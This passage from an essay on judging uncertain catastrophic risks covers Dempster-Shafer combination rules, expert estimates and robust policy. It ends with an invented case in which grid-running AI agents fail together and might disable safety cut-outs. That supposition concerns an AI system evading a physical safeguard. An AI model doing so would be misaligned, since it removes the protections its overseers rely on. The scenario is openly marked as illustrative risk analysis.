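| Reliable | Reliable | 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.60 | Impossible |

The two sources can't both be reliable, so the 0.60 measures the conflict between them. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and divides each of the other products by their total, 0.40. This gives 0.50 for Mustard, 0.375 for Plum and 0.125 for ignorance. Belief in Mustard's guilt falls from 0.80, based on Mrs Peacock's word alone, to 0.50, and the plausibility of his guilt is 0.625.

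The computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh objected that discarding conflict can give absurd answers. Suppose one doctor is 99% sure that a patient has meningitis and gives a brain tumour a 1% chance. Another is 99% sure of concussion and also gives a tumour a 1% chance. The tumour is the only diagnosis that both consider possible, so Dempster's rule makes it certain, even though both doctors thought it very unlikely.

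Much of the absurdity comes from each doctor's certainty that the other's diagnosis is wrong. If each instead assigns 97% to the favoured diagnosis, 1% to a tumour and 2% to ignorance, the same rule gives the tumour only about 1.3%. But almost total conflict is also a sign that somebody's stated confidence is wrong, and Dempster's rule hides that sign by discarding the conflict. Yager's rule instead counts conflict as ignorance. For the two witnesses, it leaves Belief in Mustard's guilt at 0.20 and raises its Plausibility to 0.85. Yager's rule is better if the conflict makes the jury doubt the 80% and 75% figures, and Dempster's is better if the jury still trusts them.

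The rule used to combine expert estimates can matter less than what the experts meant by them. Lohn imagines two independent experts who are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. If the rest of each assessment is ignorance, the combined Belief is 32%, because each expert adds some evidence for catastrophe and neither offers any against it. If the rest is evidence for survival, Dempster's rule gives 4.2%, which is lower than either expert's figure.

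Bayesian reasoning also gives 4.2%, provided that both experts started from a prior of 50% and each saw different evidence that lowered it. If both started from 1%, their evidence raised the probability a great deal, and combining it gives about 81%. The formula is therefore unreliable for published estimates of doom unless the experts' priors are known. Most of these experts have also read the same arguments. For experts who are interpreting shared evidence, Lohn recommends a method that gives a result close to an average.

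Bayesians make the more basic objection that a minister needs a probability to decide whether to act. For the assessment [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], Belief is 0.1% and Plausibility is 99.7%. The halt is worthwhile above 0.5%, which lies between them, so she cannot tell from these two numbers whether to order it. If she always acted on Plausibility, she would pay for protection against almost any danger that nobody had studied, and if she always acted on Belief, she would ignore new dangers until evidence arrived.

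Lohn's formula gives her 25%. Sharing the ignorance equally between catastrophe and survival would give her almost 50%. Both are far above 0.5%, so either formula would justify a worldwide halt on almost no evidence. She would do better to use Belief and Plausibility to describe the evidence, and to defend her probability separately, including whatever she assumes about what nobody knows. The computer scientist Judea Pearl, a frequent critic of the theory, accepts that descriptive use, and Lohn quotes him as calling it "a rich language for describing the evidence gathered".

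### Policies that help at every estimate

A government can avoid some of this difficulty by looking for policies that would help whichever estimate is right, as Narayanan and Kapoor recommend in AI as Normal Technology. Officials would test each policy against the whole range of estimates instead of choosing the best policy for a single probability. In a long essay of the same name, the two argue that governments should aim to reduce uncertainty and rely mainly on resilience, meaning society's ability to absorb a shock and recover. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) calls resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. Stocks of protective equipment, for example, would be useful in both natural and engineered epidemics.

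Baum similarly argues that an action which reduces a risk without any downside is good whatever the size of the risk. Few actions qualify, because nearly all cost money that could go to something else. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* acknowledges that governments have so far been reluctant to invest in resilience. When two worthwhile measures compete for one budget, officials still have to rank the risks.

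A policy can also help at every estimate of the risk and still be far from enough. The earlier invented comparison between an incident-reporting scheme and a worldwide halt to AI development shows this. At a risk of 0.1%, the scheme gains about $80 billion after costs, and the halt loses about $16 trillion. At 10%, the scheme gains about $8 trillion, but the halt gains about $395 trillion. A government that chooses only the scheme never loses money, but if the risk is 10%, it gives up most of what it could have saved.

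Some choices have no such middle option. Brookhaven's physicists could start their collider or leave it off, and a regulator must either allow a laboratory to make mirror ribosomes or forbid it. Delay is sometimes possible, but it has drawbacks too, and when a technology is already in use, putting off a decision means letting that use continue. In these cases somebody has to judge whether the risk is above or below the threshold.

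### An invented claim, assessed

Researchers seldom list their doubts so that others can check them one by one. A small pilot study in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) examined ten papers on AI alignment. Nine discussed their limitations, but none cited an independent check of its main claim. An audit of eight papers found almost no structured lists of uncertainties. A table with one row for each kind of evidence is a simple way to list them.

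Suppose electricity companies in most large countries are letting AI agents from one supplier run their grids and dismissing the staff who could run them by hand. A campaigner warns that if this goes on, there is at least a 1% chance that, within 20 years, the agents will fail together and cause civilisational collapse. The claim is invented, and so is all the evidence in the table except the Indian blackout.

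| Evidence | What it supports | Main weakness | What would change the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident: after a faulty update, agents at three companies cut off power on the same afternoon, and staff restored it in six hours | Agents from one supplier can fail together | It is one event with one cause, and it was small | Trials of faulty updates on simulated grids |
| Scenario: agents overload large transformers that take two years to replace | There may be a way for an outage to last | The author chose every detail | A test on a spare transformer |
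| History: in July 2012 a blackout hit parts of India with about 600 million people, and most had power again within a day | Huge blackouts can be short | Trained staff restarted an undamaged grid | A drill in which a region restarts without its agents |
| Calculation: automatic cut-outs would save 97% of transformers | Long outages are unlikely | It assumes that agents can't disable the cut-outs | An audit of what the agents can reach |
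| Experts: a Delphi panel of 12 grid engineers gives a median of 0.2% | People who know grids think the campaigner's figure is too high | They relied on the same calculation, and none studies how societies collapse | A second panel with specialists in food supply and disaster recovery |

The claim has three steps. An assessor who has read this evidence might give a 10% chance that a shared failure shuts down most of the world's grids within 20 years. She might then give a 10% chance that, if this happens, the power stays off for months, and a 20% chance that civilisation collapses if it does. Multiplying these gives 0.2%, which matches the engineers' median. The match should hardly increase her confidence, because she and the engineers both relied on the calculation about cut-outs.

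She also thinks each of her three numbers could be four times too high or too low. Multiplying all the low values gives 0.003%, and multiplying all the high ones gives nearly 13%. Beard and colleagues warn that this exaggerates the uncertainty, since all the errors would have to be in the same direction. If the errors are independent, and she is 90% confident in the range for each step, the 90% range for the product is roughly 0.02% to 2%.

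She would report a probability of about 0.2%, a range of 0.02% to 2%, and low confidence, because nobody has observed anything like the last step. The campaigner's 1% is inside the range, so the evidence neither establishes nor refutes her claim.

The right figure for a decision is the average over the range, which is a little under 0.6% because the high values pull it up. Suppose that keeping trained staff and practising a restart by hand is worthwhile if the risk is above 0.01%, and banning agents from running grids is worthwhile if it is above 1%. Keeping the staff is then worthwhile across the whole range, and they would also be useful after storms and ordinary faults. The ban is not worthwhile at 0.6%, but it would be if the true risk were near the top of the range.

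The audit is the cheapest way to make progress. If it showed that the agents could disable the cut-outs, the assessor might raise the chance of a long outage from 10% to 40%, which would bring the average to about 2% and justify the ban. The regulator should therefore require companies to keep the staff now. It should also pay for the audit and announce, before seeing the result, what finding would lead to a ban.
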